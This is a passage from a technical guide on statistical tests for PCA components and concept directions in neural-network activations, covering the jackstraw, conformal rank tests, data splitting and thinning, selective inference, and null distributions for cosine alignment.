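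False positives plausibly occur together. If two null coordinates happen to be correlated in the sample, each one pulls the component towards itself while the other is being tested, so both are likely to get small p-values. The average number of false positives can then be correct while some datasets contain far too many.

Splitting the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, point out that projecting new observations onto a direction uses their own values. Each held-out score includes the tested coordinate's value multiplied by its loading, so the score and the coordinate remain correlated. In pure noise with 4,096 coordinates, this increases the spread of the correlations by only about 1% with 100 held-out inputs, but makes it about 5 times as large with 100,000. Subtracting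 the coordinate's contribution from the held-out scores before testing removes this built-in correlation.

### Coordinates with unequal variances

No published work appears to use the jackstraw on neural-network activations. The closest is probably *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024), which applies a version of it to brain-imaging data, using the shortcut that keeps the original scores. In principle the method is simple to adapt, with neurons or other coordinates replacing genes and inputs replacing tissue samples, but activations break several of its assumptions.

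Step 7 compares every coordinate with the same pool of null statistics. Neufeld and colleagues show that this is valid only if the statistic has the same null distribution for every coordinate. They simulated 200 cells and ten unrelated genes, five with an average count of 1 and five with an average of 10. The jackstraw p-values looked evenly spread when pooled across all ten genes, but they were too small for some genes and too large for others. The low-count genes vary more after the log transformation, so they probably influenced the component more and were probably the genes whose p-values were too small.

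Coordinates in a language model also differ in variance. Under the generalised spiked model of Dey and Lee, the inflation factor for a null coordinate with noise variance v is

λ/(λ − v)

Suppose λ is 22, a tenth of the coordinates have a noise variance of 5.5, and the rest have 0.5. The factors are then 1.33 and 1.02. A pooled jackstraw at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 12% of the noisier null coordinates and 4% of the quieter ones. The overall error rate would be correct, but a disproportionate share of the false positives would be high-variance coordinates, which an analyst is most likely to notice.

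Standardising each coordinate before PCA, as the examples in the package manual do, largely fixes this problem. It also changes the component, so the results no longer apply to the direction found in the raw activations.

The alternative is to compare each coordinate only with shuffled copies of itself. Chung and Storey did this for the yeast genes, using 1,000 shuffles per gene, which required almost six million runs of PCA. The p-values were very similar to those from a pooled analysis with ten runs. The two methods may not agree as closely on activations, but shuffling each coordinate separately is feasible when there are few inputs. PCA on 200 inputs needs only the 200 × 200 matrix XX′, and shuffling one coordinate changes only that coordinate's contribution to it. At one millisecond per run, 1,000 shuffles for each of 4,096 coordinates would take a little over an hour.

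If one coordinate has far more variance than the rest, the first component nearly matches that coordinate. Shuffling the coordinate and rerunning PCA gives a first component that nearly matches the shuffled values, so the F-statistic stays very large. The coordinate's original F-statistic is therefore not unusual compared with those from its shuffled copies, even though its loading is close to 1. This result is correct because the jackstraw tests for a pattern shared with other coordinates, and the dominant coordinate does not share one.

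A pooled analysis would be misleading. The dominant coordinate would supply about one in 4,096 of the null statistics, all of them very large. Its p-value would be at most about 0.00024, so it would look highly significant. Almost no other coordinate could get a p-value below 0.00024, which is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction. Analysts should first check for dominant coordinates, and either standardise them or remove them and rerun PCA.

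### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers may prefer to test the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on controlling the language in which a model writes, gives the standard formula for the feature values:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the activation, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature is a function of the same activation vector. The jackstraw can test different things depending on where the analyst runs PCA.

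If PCA uses the raw activations, shuffling a feature doesn't change the component, so step 4 has no effect and the jackstraw can't correct the test. Before the ReLU, the covariance between a feature and the scores is exactly the sample eigenvalue times the dot product of the feature's weights with the component. The test therefore concerns the angle between the feature's weights and the component, and shuffling inputs can't test that angle.

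If PCA uses the matrix of feature values, the jackstraw can run as intended, but its null hypothesis is rarely plausible. Two features with similar weights tend to be active on the same inputs, so they form a shared pattern even if they are near-duplicates of one concept. In a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the K largest features for each input, one active feature can prevent another from being active. Shuffling a feature then creates rows with K + 1 or K − 1 active features, which the autoencoder would never produce. A significant result may reflect only these built-in dependencies.

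Sparsity also makes pooling less reliable. A feature active on two of 200 inputs has a very different null distribution from one active on 100, even if both have the same variance. Comparing each feature with its own shuffled copies avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues recommend shuffling very few variables, perhaps only one, when many are strongly correlated. A Bonferroni correction remains valid when the features are dependent, provided that each p-value is valid.

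Significance is also a poor measure of a feature's importance, because with enough inputs almost every feature or neuron will have a detectable loading. In a study of trauma patients, Chung and Storey estimated that 62% of 54,675 gene measurements were associated with the first component and 39% with the ninth. An interpretability paper with similar results would need to report the size of the loadings to show which neurons matter.

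### Related inputs

Like labels, a coordinate's values may not be exchangeable across prompts that share templates. Suppose 200 prompts come from ten templates, with 20 prompts each, and both the scores and an unrelated coordinate depend only on the template. Their correlation then has a standard deviation of about 0.33, as expected from ten observations. Shuffling the 200 values individually gives a standard deviation of only 0.07, so a nominal 5% test would wrongly flag such a coordinate about 70% of the time. In this example, shuffling whole templates instead of individual prompts corrects the problem.

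### Why transposing the method fails for inputs

One could try swapping rows and columns and using the jackstraw to test which inputs have high scores. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* (Chung, 2020) uses a similar method to test whether individual cells belong to the clusters assigned by an algorithm. For a few cells, the method replaces each cell's values with random draws from that cell's own values across genes, then repeats the clustering. In a simulation with 1,000 cells and 100 genes, the double test gave a p-value of 0.78 for this method and less than 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the ordinary test.

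However, the method's model assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every column, and the simulation met this condition. Chung's first real example used the top ten principal components as columns, and their variances differ by construction.

The failure can be severe for activations. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50, the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, and all are independent. The first component is almost identical to the large coordinate, so real scores have a standard deviation of about 50. Shuffling an input's values across coordinates nearly always moves its large value elsewhere, so its shuffled score is typically around 1. About 97% of the inputs would look significant at the 5% level, although none is unusual.

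Standardising the coordinates puts them on the same scale, but their values still aren't exchangeable. Some coordinates are usually near zero with occasional large values, others vary symmetrically, and many are correlated. Shuffling the values within a row destroys these patterns and produces a vector unlike anything the model would compute.

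## Testing which inputs have high scores

Inputs can be tested using only the original PCA, although the jackstraw doesn't apply to them. The test works because PCA treats all rows alike, so an input that is no different from the others is equally likely to have any rank.

### Ranking an input among its peers

Suppose that, before running PCA, an analyst suspects that one prompt is unusual and collects 199 reference prompts to compare it with. The analyst runs PCA on all 200 together and computes

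p = (number of inputs whose absolute score is at least the suspect's, including the suspect) / 200

If three reference prompts score higher than the suspect, p = 4/200 = 0.02. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect and the references are exchangeable. Reordering the rows reorders the absolute scores without changing their values, so the suspect is equally likely to have any rank. This is a label permutation test in which the label marks a single input. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such a rank a conformal p-value and interpret it as a permutation test of whether one observation is an outlier.

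The scores depend on one another because every row helps determine the direction, but the test is still valid because it needs only exchangeability. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that scoring rules learned from the data can give scores that are exchangeable but not independent. The test uses absolute scores because the sign of a component is arbitrary. In the four-prompt table, the first prompt scores 6 and the last −6, so they tie in absolute score and either one would get p = 2/4. With four prompts, no p-value could be below 1/4.

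*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a less strict condition, under which the scoring rule may use some of the reference inputs in any way, as long as it treats the remaining references and the tested inputs symmetrically. An analyst could therefore set aside 50 of the 199 reference prompts and use their scores to decide which component to test. The tested prompt would be ranked against only the other 149, so the smallest possible p-value would rise from 1/200 to 1/150.

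A small p-value shows that the suspect differs from the references, but the difference may be unrelated to the concept the component seems to express. The suspect's vector may only be longer. Suppose the activations are pure noise with 4,096 coordinates, and the suspect's vector is 22% longer than the rest, which gives it 1.5 times the variance. The formulas of Lee and colleagues, with inputs and coordinates swapped, imply that the suspect would account for about 73% of the sum of squared scores on the first component. It would rank first almost every time. Scaling all the vectors to the same length before PCA removes this effect, and the test stays valid because the scaling treats every row alike.

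The analyst must also choose which input to test before seeing the scores. When n inputs are ranked against each other, the top one always gets p = 1/n, and a Bonferroni correction for n candidates raises this to 1, so the ranking can never show that the top input is special. The analyst needs references that are not themselves candidates. With ten candidates, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires at least 199 references. For larger searches, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* derives upper limits on the share of false discoveries that hold for all cut-offs at once, so the analyst can choose the cut-off after seeing the p-values.

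Unusual inputs among the references make the test less sensitive. If ten of the 199 references have extreme scores, a suspect input that scores above all the others but below these ten gets p = 11/200, or 0.055. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination makes rank-based p-values too large.

### Mixing in-sample and held-out scores

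The test fails if the PCA included the suspect but not the references. In pure noise with 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the suspect's in-sample score has a spread of 5.5 noise units, while scores of new inputs have a spread of 1. The suspect therefore ranks above all of 199 new prompts about 60% of the time. Each time, the test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.005, which should occur only once in 200 tests.

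Comparing an in-sample score with a theoretical noise level has the same fault, and flags 72% of pure-noise inputs at the 5% level. The opposite error, comparing a new input's score with in-sample scores, hides real outliers. In the pure-noise example, a new input would need a score of about 11 noise units to reach the top 5% of in-sample scores.

One could try to put the two kinds of score on the same scale. Lee and colleagues estimate λ from the sample eigenvalue ℓ, using

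λ̂ = (ℓ + 1 − γ + √((ℓ + 1 − γ)² − 4ℓ)) / 2

and then divide held-out scores by the shrinkage factor that this estimate implies. For ℓ = 33.5 and γ = 20.48, λ̂ is about 11, so the correction makes held-out scores about 3 times as large. This is useful for plotting old and new inputs together. As a basis for p-values it is weaker, because it assumes equal noise and a component above the detection threshold, and the analyst may be running the test precisely because neither is certain.

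### Holding inputs out

To test inputs that arrive later, or to interpret the component before deciding what to test, an analyst needs a direction that the tested inputs did not influence.

The simplest way to test which inputs have high scores is to split the data once, run PCA on one half, and project the other half onto the resulting direction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studies this design for scoring rules in general. It treats the training data as fixed and ranks each new observation among separate calibration data. The test stays valid whatever the analyst does with the training half, including reading the extreme prompts, naming the component and choosing its sign. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues count this as a main advantage of splitting, because the analyst can improvise the exploration and doesn't have to describe it formally. The drawback is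 that the test doesn't cover the inputs in the training half.

Leave-one-out projection, which Lee and colleagues used to measure shrinkage, scores each input on a direction that PCA finds from the other inputs. With 200 inputs, this means running PCA 200 times, each time on a 199 × 199 matrix of dot products, which takes little compute. The procedure treats all inputs alike, so the rank test remains valid when applied to the absolute values of these scores.

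Leaving an input out of the PCA also stops it from pulling the direction towards itself. The suspect input whose vector was 22% longer than the rest would be in the top 5% only about 11% of the time, compared with almost always when it was included. Near-copies of an input have to be left out too, because they would also pull the direction towards it.

Cross-fitting is a compromise that needs less computation. The analyst divides the inputs at random into, say, five folds, finds the direction from four of them and scores the fifth, then repeats this for each of the other folds. This gives every input a held-out score with only five runs of PCA.

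### Matching components across folds

Components can change sign or order between runs, so pooling the raw scores could combine opposite ends of the same component or scores from different components.

To make signs consistent across runs, the analyst can pick one run's direction as a reference and flip any direction whose dot product with it is negative. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*, use a similar rule to match two halves of a dataset. They compute a test statistic for every feature in each half, multiply the two statistics for each feature and add the products. A negative total means the labels are reversed between the halves. If three features have statistics of 4, −3 and 0.5 in one half and −3.5, 2.8 and 0.3 in the other, the total is about −22, so the labels in one half need flipping.

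Wang and colleagues' method tests features, and it also works when the first principal component replaces the cluster labels. They prove that the sign rule is right with high probability if the total signal is strong enough relative to the number of features. If the component is weak and there are thousands of coordinates, the total can have the wrong sign by chance. They also recommend repeating the split many times, because the selected features can vary a lot between splits.

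An analyst who tests signed scores shouldn't choose the sign from the held-out scores. For example, flipping each fold so that its average score is positive would shift the pooled scores upwards even in pure noise. The analyst can safely use a few anchor prompts that belong to no fold instead, flipping each direction so that the anchors' average score is positive. Testing absolute scores also avoids the problem, because they don't depend on the sign.

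To match the order of components, the analyst can pair those with the largest absolute cosine. This fails when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because PCA then mixes the two components differently in each run. When there are many more inputs than coordinates, the standard approximation for how far component 1 tilts towards component 2 has a standard deviation, in radians, of

√(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂|

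With λ₁ = 11, λ₂ = 10 and 160 inputs, the tilt is 0.83 radians, or about 47 degrees. The approximation is inaccurate for a tilt this large, but it shows that the components are heavily mixed. Reducing the tilt to 0.1 radians would take about 11,000 inputs. The formulas of Lee and colleagues also do not apply when eigenvalues are tied.

When the data don't distinguish two directions, no matching rule can recover them. The analyst can instead measure each input's distance from zero in the plane of the two components, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the input's scores. This distance doesn't depend on how PCA rotated the components within that plane, ordered them or chose their signs.

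### What splitting costs

Each input held out for testing leaves one fewer for finding the direction. The equal-noise formulas give the size of this loss for 200 inputs with 4,096 coordinates.

| Scheme | Inputs in each PCA | Detection threshold for λ | Cosine with true direction, λ = 11 | Score correlation, λ = 11 | Score correlation, λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs held out | 200 | 5.5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
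| Leave-one-out | 199 | 5.5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Ten folds | 180 | 5.8 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five folds | 160 | 6.1 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| One split in half | 100 | 7.4 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0 |

For a component with λ = 11, halving the data harms the estimate of the direction much more than it harms the scores. An input 4 standard deviations out on the true component would appear, on average, 3.6 standard deviations out with leave-one-out and 3.1 with a half split. For λ = 7, the half split does not find the component at all, but the other schemes still do. The half split also leaves at most 99 references for each tested input, so no p-value can be below 0.01.

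Leave-one-out is therefore the best choice for testing inputs from a small, fixed set. A single split makes sense when new inputs are easy to get, or when the analyst wants to explore freely before testing anything.

### Data thinning

Splitting by rows leaves some inputs out of each step. Data thinning instead divides every number in the table into two parts, so every input appears in both. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* for problems with one unknown quantity per observation, where splitting by rows leaves nothing to evaluate.

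Suppose a measurement X is normally distributed with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The analyst chooses a fraction ε between 0 and 1 for the first part, draws random noise ζ with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and sets

X₁ = εX + ζ
X₂ = X − X₁ = (1 − ε)X − ζ

The shared X adds ε(1 − ε)σ² to the covariance of the two parts, and the shared ζ subtracts the same amount, so the covariance is zero. Because the parts are jointly normal, this makes them independent. For example, if X = 6, σ² = 4 and ε = 0.5, then ζ has variance 1, and a draw of ζ = 0.8 gives X₁ = 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 and X₂ = 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The analyst can run PCA on the first parts to find a direction, then score every input using the second parts, whose noise had no influence on that direction.

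Thinning can make a direction harder to detect than splitting by rows does. With ε = 0.5, each part has half as much signal variance relative to its noise. In the equal-noise example with 200 inputs, this raises the detection threshold from 5.5 to 10.1, compared with 7.4 for splitting the rows in half. A larger ε makes directions easier for PCA to detect but leaves the scores noisier. In simulated data from Neufeld and colleagues, with 250 observations, 100 variables and ten components, thinning missed the weakest components with ε = 0.5 but gave the correct number with ε = 0.8.

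They also applied thinning to gene activity in 2,700 blood cells, where the data are counts. If a count follows a Poisson distribution, the analyst can thin it without estimating its variance, by flipping a coin to assign each counted molecule to one part or the other. After filtering, each part had 2,638 cells and 2,000 genes. They ran PCA on one part and measured how well its first K components reproduced the other. The error was lowest at K = 7. Without thinning, the error falls with every added component, so analysts have to look for an elbow in the curve. For these data, the elbow was at about seven components, while other rules of thumb gave as many as 12.

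**Thinning a covariance matrix.** Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix* how to split a sample covariance matrix into independent parts without knowing the true covariance. This helps when the original data are unavailable and only their sample covariance matrix remains. The method assumes that the original rows were independent draws from one normal distribution.

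1. Decompose (n − 1)S into its eigenvectors V and eigenvalues D².
2. Draw a random matrix Q with n − 1 rows and perpendicular columns of length 1.
3. Compute QDV′. Its rows are independent draws with the true covariance and mean zero.
4. Divide these rows into groups and compute a covariance matrix for each group.

An analyst could find a component from one group's covariance matrix and measure the variance along it in another group. In a simulation with 250 observations of ten variables, Dharamshi and colleagues used the method to tune a different model by cross-validation and got the same setting as when they split the original rows. But the method can't be used to test which inputs have high scores, because each regenerated row is a random mixture of all the original rows and doesn't correspond to any particular prompt.

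### Why thinning does not suit activations

The normal recipe assumes that each input has a fixed true value and that the measurement adds noise of known variance. Activations have no such noise, apart from rounding. With σ² = 0, the recipe adds no noise, so the two parts are rescaled copies of the same numbers. Running PCA on one copy and scoring the inputs on the other is therefore ordinary double dipping.

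Splitting the data with the wrong variance leaves the parts correlated. Neufeld and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes a variance of τ² when the true noise variance is σ², the parts have covariance ε(1 − ε)(σ² − τ²). The correlation is positive if the analyst underestimates the noise, so some double dipping remains, and negative if the analyst overestimates it.

The variance of each column overestimates the noise variance whenever the inputs differ by more than noise. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences for clustered data. Suppose a coordinate has two equally common groups with means of −3 and 3 and a noise variance of 1. The column variance is 1 + 9 = 10. Thinning with τ² = 10 and ε = 0.5 gives the two parts a correlation of −0.82 within each group. If a clustering algorithm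 then wrongly divides one of these groups using the first parts, the second parts will also differ, in the opposite direction, and a t-test will show a difference that doesn't exist. Hivert and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the analyst needs the clusters to estimate the noise and needs the noise to find the clusters. PCA has the same problem, because the components being tested contribute to the column variance.

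An analyst could instead treat all the variation between inputs as noise. If the inputs were draws from one normal distribution, thinning with the full covariance would make the parts independent. But then a prompt's score in one part would contain no information about its score in the other, so the method would be useless for learning about individual prompts. The analyst also can't estimate the noise from a single activation. Dharamshi and colleagues cite a proof that a single vector with unknown covariance can't be thinned if it has more than one coordinate.

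*Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) relaxes the assumptions by thinning an approximately normal statistic instead of the data. It makes no assumption about how individual observations are distributed, and it gives valid confidence intervals after penalised regression has selected a model. The "score" in its title is a term from regression theory, unrelated to PCA scores. The approach suits quantities that combine many observations, but a single input's score on a component is not such a quantity.

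The nearest equivalent to repeated measurement is to write each prompt in two ways, find the direction from one set of wordings and score the other set on it. This checks whether high scores stay high after rewording. It doesn't remove the bias, because the direction is still partly fitted to the content that both wordings share.

### Conditional inference after clustering

Conditional selective inference uses all the data both to choose the hypothesis and to test it. To account for this reuse, it changes the null distribution to include only noise that would have led the analyst to the same hypothesis. Statisticians have developed this method in most detail for clusters, where splitting the data by rows fails. Clustering half the inputs gives no labels for the other half, and assigning those inputs to the nearest cluster uses the same values that the analyst wants to test. A PCA direction,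 however, can be applied directly to new inputs.

In an example with four inputs and one coordinate, the values are −1.2, −0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, and the noise variance is 1. A clustering algorithm that finds the best division into two groups puts the negative values in one group and the positive values in the other. The group means differ by 2.

1. If the analyst had fixed the groups in advance, the difference in means would follow a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.046.
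2. Now slide the two groups towards or away from each other, without changing the distances within each group. The algorithm finds the same groups only when their means are more than 0.55 apart.
3. Divide the probability of a difference beyond 2 by the probability of a difference beyond 0.55. This gives 0.046/0.585, or about 0.08.

With more coordinates and inputs, the analyst still moves the data along a single line and finds the parts of that line where the algorithm would return the same clusters. This is the hard step, and each clustering method needs its own derivation.

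The review by Neufeld and colleagues compares several methods on gene data from 1,999 blood cells of two known types. In tests of 1,000 genes for differences between the estimated clusters, the ordinary method found 800 with p < 0.01, and the conditional method found 686, including 633 of those 800. Most of the ordinary method's findings therefore remained significant under the conditional method when the two cell types were clearly different. On 1,000 cells of a single type, the conditional p-values were reasonably close to uniform, while thinning gave p-values that were too small. But small changes in how the researchers built the single-type dataset made the conditional method perform much worse, and its results also depended on the clustering algorithm's random seed.

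### Why conditioning costs power

Suppose an analyst tests the largest of 100 measurements, conditioning on its being the largest and on the value of the second largest. If the largest is 2.8 and the second largest is 2.4, the one-sided p-value is the probability that noise exceeds 2.8 divided by the probability that it exceeds 2.4, or 0.0026/0.0082 = 0.31. The only evidence left is the gap between the two values. If the largest is 5 instead, p is about 0.00004, so conditioning weakens the evidence only slightly when the gap is large. When the gap is small, the confidence intervals can be enormous. The review cites a proof that the average width of these conditional intervals is infinite.

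A Bonferroni correction avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee. In the review's simulation with one real effect of size 4 among 100 candidates, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the true value in 98.3% of all datasets, but in only 81.1% of those where a wrong candidate was selected.

Adding a little randomness to the selection recovers much of the lost power. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, apply this to clustering that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Their algorithm picks the pair to merge at random, with probability proportional to exp(−distance/τ), where τ is a small fraction of the average distance across the available pairs. The randomness mainly affects choices between pairs with similar distances. For example, if τ is 0.1 times the average distance and the only two pairs have distances 1 and 2, the algorithm picks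 the closer pair 99.9% of the time. If the distances are 1 and 1.1, it does so about 72% of the time.

Because the choice of which pair to merge is partly random, data in which another pair was slightly closer could still have produced the same merge, but with lower probability. The null distribution therefore has no sharp cut-off, as it would if the closest pair were always merged. Wu and colleagues derive an exact p-value for every merge, using all the data and treating the noise variance as unknown. In their simulations, the method had substantially more power than earlier conditional tests. It assumes independent normal noise with the same variance in every coordinate, which describes activations poorly.

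### Clusters in a network's latent space

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to interpretability research. A neural network (the encoder) turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the observations by those lists. The method then tests whether the clusters differ in one of the original measurements, such as the activity of a gene.

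The encoder consists of linear steps and ReLUs, so it is linear within each of many regions of the input space. The method tracks every region the data pass through as they move along the line, then combines the stretches that give the same final clusters. The test is more powerful when it conditions only on those clusters, rather than also on the regions and intermediate steps.

Mizui and colleagues make two assumptions that would be hard to meet with a language model. The original measurements must be normally distributed with known covariance, but prompts are text. The encoder must also be a function the analyst can follow exactly along a line, but the attention and normalisation steps in transformers are not piecewise linear. The method also requires that the encoder was not trained on the tested data, but analysts could usually meet this requirement more easily, by writing new prompts.

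### What a conditional test for PCA scores would need

A PCA direction is harder to condition on than a set of clusters. There are finitely many ways to divide 200 inputs into clusters, and a range of data values can produce the same division. Almost any change in the data changes the PCA direction, so conditioning on it means fixing thousands of numbers exactly.

Suppose the analyst conditions on the direction a and on everything perpendicular to it. Write the centred activation matrix as

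X = sa′ + R

where s is the list of scores and R is what remains after removing the component. For a to be a principal component, s must be perpendicular to every column of R. With 200 inputs, centring leaves 199 dimensions for s. If there are 4,096 coordinates, the columns of R normally fill 198 of them. Only one dimension is left, so the scores can all grow or shrink together but can't change relative to one another. Which input scores highest is already fixed, and there is nothing left to test.

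Existing conditional tests for PCA are therefore tests of other quantities. Perry and colleagues condition on the singular vectors, which fixes the relative scores in the same way, and test the strength of the component, the only quantity still free. Liu and Panigrahi choose the number of components by cross-validation and then test coefficients in a regression on those components. No published method appears to give conditional p-values for the scores of individual inputs.

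Such a method might be possible when there are many more inputs than coordinates. With 100,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the scores could still vary in about 96,000 dimensions after conditioning on a and R. But at that sample size, in-sample scores in pure noise are only about 1.2 times too spread out, and the rank test is exact anyway.

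## Choosing a null distribution for alignment with a concept

Researchers also make claims about a direction as a whole, for example that a component matches a concept direction from another dataset, or that adding it to the activations changes a model's behaviour because it encodes the concept. The evidence is a cosine or a behavioural effect, and the analyst has to know how large it would be for a direction unrelated to the concept. Analysts generate unrelated directions in several ways, and the choice can determine whether a result looks very strong or unremarkable.

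| Null | What it holds fixed | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Length | The direction does better than one chosen without looking at the activations |
| Directions matched to the activation covariance | How much activations vary along each direction | The direction does better than a typical direction of variation |
| Directions inside the top components | The subspace where activations vary most | Lying in that subspace is not enough to explain the result |
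| Sign-randomised directions | The contrast pairs and the way the direction is built from them | The result depends on a consistent difference between positive and negative prompts |
| The same analysis on a network with random weights | Inputs, labels, architecture and method | Training contributed to the result |

### Random directions

In a model with 5,120 coordinates, a cosine of 0.10 is about seven standard deviations above the average for random directions. As with split-half agreement, this benchmark is too low, because almost any two directions computed from real activations will pass it.

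In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found, for each of four topics, the four-dimensional subspace that best separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The overlap between these subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.513. Random subspaces would overlap by 4/5120, or 0.00078, so 0.513 is 657 times chance. But subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.801, more than 1,000 times chance. Nadaf therefore relied on a different comparison, which showed that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lies outside the shared style subspace. The factor of 657 mostly reflects the width of the model. If the relevant activations had an effective dimension of 40, chance overlap would be around 4/40, and 0.513 would be only about five times chance.

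Henry (2026) acknowledges this problem in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. Across 29 models, removing a concept direction reduced the separation between two groups of sentences by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The random figure is close to 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a 66.3% reduction would be about 340 times the baseline in a model with 512 coordinates and 2,700 times in one with 4,096. Henry therefore does not treat the ratio as an effect size. The comparison also favors the concept directions, because Henry built each one from the difference between the group means, and removing that difference is bound to bring the groups closer together.

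Random directions are more informative when the statistic is a behavioural effect, because any large disturbance can change what a model does. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harm" direction and counted how often it switched between refusing and complying. The harm direction caused no switches across 100 prompts and two steering strengths, although an earlier experiment had found switches in 23% of replies. For 20 random directions of the same length, the 95th percentile of the switch rate was 61% at the lower strength and 83% at the higher one. Most prompts were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, and random disturbances pushed them across it. A switch rate of 23% is therefore not evidence that a direction encodes harm.

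### Directions that vary like activations

A fairer null draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix S as the activations. The average squared cosine between such a draw and a fixed unit vector v is then approximately

v′Sv / (sum of the eigenvalues of S)

which is the share of the total variance that lies along v. (The approximation is good when many directions carry variance.) For a principal component that explains 10% of the variance, the typical cosine is √0.10, or 0.32. An analyst who finds a cosine of 0.3 between that component and a concept direction has found nothing unusual, even though the random-direction null would put it more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

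The covariance describes variation around the mean, so the analyst should also subtract the mean activation before computing cosines between activations. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Any two activations then have a cosine of 4/5, whatever they represent. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) removes this shared part by subtracting the average activation over 100 baseline words. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the null similarity between concepts reached 0.805 in one comparison.

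Replacing random directions with covariance-matched ones has changed the conclusion of a published comparison. When researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, the model's predictions changed far more than when they moved the activations the same distance in a random direction, which made the autoencoder's errors seem pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison using the difference between two covariance-matched draws as the direction. The effects were then generally close to those of the reconstruction errors, though how close varied by layer. Differences between two real activations gave almost the same results as differences between covariance-matched draws.

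With real activations, the analyst doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) applies this idea to contrast pairs. It tests whether changing one property of an image, such as the number of objects, always moves the activation in the same direction. Its baseline replaces the matched pairs with random pairs of images from the same pool.

### When one coordinate dominates

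Covariance matching fails when a few coordinates have very large variance, because the covariance-matched draws point mostly along the dominant coordinate and therefore align with one another. Reblitz-Richardson found one coordinate with 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one with 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest share in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was 1.4%.

| Model | Largest share held by one coordinate | 95th percentile of absolute cosine between two draws |
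|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 0.26 |

In Qwen, two concept directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to count as unusually similar. The dominant coordinate could also account for all of the uncorrected cosine of 0.90 between Qwen's real directions for "ethics" and "moral".

A single coordinate with 59% of the variance doesn't fully explain a 95th percentile of 0.995. If the remaining 41% were spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, the 95th percentile would be about 0.74. Either other large coordinates rise and fall with the dominant one, or the variance share and the null come from different samples.

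A saturated null is easy to miss because the test result, "not significant", looks ordinary. The analyst should look at the null distribution before comparing anything with it. Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, then recompute both the concept directions and the null. The standard deviations should come from prompts with the same format and from the same token position, excluding "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention and often have extreme activations.

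As a second check, Reblitz-Richardson removes every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance instead of rescaling it. In one comparison, a refusal direction's projection onto a "moral" subspace was 0.20 after standardising, above the controls at 0.10. After the large coordinates were removed instead, the projection was 0.21, but the controls were between 0.45 and 0.55. The refusal direction therefore looked related to morality only after standardising. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case, and that the analyst should record activations at another token position or use a different prompt format. A model without dominant coordinates is a useful test of the method because it should give the same answer with and without standardising, as OLMo did.

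Standardising can also shrink the signal being tested. If activations vary strongly along some coordinate because the model uses it to represent the concept, dividing by the standard deviation reduces that variation along with the nuisance variation.

### Checking the test with a known match

An analyst who finds no alignment needs to show that the test could have detected it. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with directions for moral content, which should lie close to one another, by projecting each onto the subspace spanned by the others. At OLMo's decision token, these projections were between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile of the covariance-matched null was 0.557, so even the moral directions failed the test. A low projection at this token therefore doesn't show that a refusal direction is unrelated to morality.

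Standardising lowered the null only to 0.52, because no single coordinate was making it high. Activations at this token have a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space with 14.7 effective dimensions, a random direction has a typical projection of √(3/14.7), or 0.45, onto a three-dimensional subspace, which is about the same as the projection of the moral directions. A low participation ratio doesn't always invalidate the test, however. In GPT-OSS-20B, where the ratio was 12.8, the known moral directions reached 0.53 and the null 0.48.

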